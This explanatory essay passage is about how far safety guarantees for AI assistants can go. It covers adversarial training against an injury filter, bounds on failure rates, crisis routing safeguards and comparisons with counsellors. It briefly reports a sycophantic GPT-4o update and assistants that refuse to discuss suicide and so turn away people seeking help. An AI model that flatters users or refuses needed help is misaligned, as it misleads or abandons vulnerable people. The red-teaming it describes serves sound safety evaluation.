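Adversarial training is meant to bring a model closer to being safe on every input. People or programs look for prompts that make the model fail, and the developer trains the model on what they find. In an early test from 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research built a filter to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. People looked for injuries that got past the filter, and the team retrained it on them. After that, people needed longer to find new failures but could still find them.

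*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) treats worst-case training as the limit of CVaR as the fraction shrinks to zero. Its own method samples bad answers more often, so that the model learns from failures it would otherwise rarely produce. This could help with the one-in-1,000 hopeless reply if the reward model gives that reply a low score.

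A search that finds nothing is hard to turn into a guarantee, because the result depends on who searched and what they thought to try. Checking every input is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{235}$ possible messages of 50 tokens.

A guarantee that covers every input is realistic only when ordinary software enforces it. If a gym's assistant has no permission to cancel a membership without staff approval, no email can make it cancel one unless the permission system has a bug. But software can only enforce rules that a program can check. It can make sure that a reply includes a crisis line number, but not that the reply treats the person well.

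### What the guarantees depend on

The guarantees for trained models all refer to a particular scoring model and a particular set of prompts. Suppose the cost model flags a share $\hat p$ of test answers as bad and overlooks a further share $u$ that are also bad. Let $W$ be the largest ratio between how common a prompt is in use and how common it is in the test. The true failure rate in use then satisfies

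$$p_{\text{use}} \le W\,(\hat p + u)$$

Suppose $\hat p$ is 0.01%, $u$ is 0.001% and $W$ is 50, as in the earlier example where late-night messages made up 0.05% of use but 0.001% of the training prompts. The bound is only 0.55%, but the overlooked 0.001% could be the late-night messages. Everyone who sends one would then get a bad answer, and the bound would still hold.

A developer who certifies a model with the cost model alone effectively assumes that $u$ is zero and $W$ is one. Estimating $u$ requires judgements from someone who can recognise what the cost model misses, and estimating $W$ requires knowing which prompts are missing. Both estimates therefore need some of the feedback whose absence caused the problem.

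### Safeguards outside training

Developers can also limit the damage from failures that training leaves behind. In October 2025 OpenAI described moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanding access to crisis hotlines and reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. Published error rates for such measures are scarce:

| Measure | How it can fail | Known error rate |
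|---|---|---|
| Routing to a safer model | The detector misses the message, or the safer model also answers badly | None in OpenAI's post |
| Crisis-line banner | The detector misses the message | ChatGPT Health's banner appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal patients |
| Referral to people | The person doesn't call, or nobody is available | None in OpenAI's post |
| Limits by age | The system misjudges the user's age | About one user in ten for OpenAI's system, according to press reports |
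| Repair | Nobody notices the failure, or the new version fails in other ways | None in OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update |

Suppose a detector catches 90% of crisis messages and sends them to a model that fails 2% of the time, while the ordinary model fails 10% of the time. If the missed messages are no harder than the rest, the overall failure rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. But if the ordinary model fails on 60% of the missed messages, because it overlooks the same hints as the detector, the overall rate is 7.8%. Extra safeguards help most when they don't miss the same cases. If one written definition of self-harm guides the training, the detector and the tests, they probably do miss the same cases, and OpenAI's safety summaries could miss them too.

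False alarms do little harm with routing, because someone who only wanted sleep tips gets a more careful answer. The developer can therefore make the detector very sensitive.

False alarms take much more work to handle when people review them. The detector in the earlier example flagged 11,335 of every million users. At that rate, a service with 900 million weekly users would flag about 10 million people a week, and spending ten minutes on each would take more than 42,000 full-time staff. A large service can have people review only a small fraction of flagged conversations, so for everyone else "referral" usually means showing a phone number. A crisis service with a few thousand users could offer much more.

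Limits on use can be very reliable, but they can also block helpful conversations. An assistant that refuses to discuss suicide at all won't encourage it, but it may turn away someone who has told nobody else about their suicidal thoughts.

Once someone has identified a problem, developers can fix it quickly if an earlier version of the model doesn't have it. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because a better earlier version existed. If every version has answered the late-night message with sleep tips, there is no better version to restore, and a newly trained model needs new tests.

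### Comparison with human professionals

Counsellors and doctors can't offer absolute guarantees either. They miss warning signs, have bad days and disagree with each other, as the psychiatrists who rated 360 answers did. Crisis lines stay open even though their staff aren't safe on every call. It would be unreasonable to hold assistants to a standard that no person meets, and a ban could leave some people with no help.

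This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't show that assistants are already good enough. OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs than physicians is relevant, but it comes from written answers to representative health questions, not from live conversations with people in crisis.

A fair comparison would give professionals and the assistant similar people to talk to, and have reviewers judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved the assistant. If the true failure rates were 1% and 2%, it would take about 2,300 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The reviewers would have to record how serious each failure was, and researchers would ideally find out what happened to people afterwards. The researchers would also need to account for what a professional can do outside the conversation, such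 as calling an ambulance or checking in the next day.

An average failure rate also leaves out how failures cluster. Suppose each of 1,000 counsellors has a 1% chance of holding a dangerous misconception. About ten of them will hold it, and their colleagues may notice. If a single model has the same 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that none of its users are affected and a 1% chance that all of them are. The expected number of people affected is the same, and the developer can correct the model everywhere at once. Until that happens, users can't escape the mistake by starting a new chat, whereas someone who calls a crisis line again might reach a different counsellor.

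The right comparison also depends on what the person would otherwise have done. An assistant that misses a tenth of indirect hints could be worse than a therapist the person can already call at night. It might still be much better than speaking to nobody, unless a bad answer makes things worse or discourages the person from asking again.
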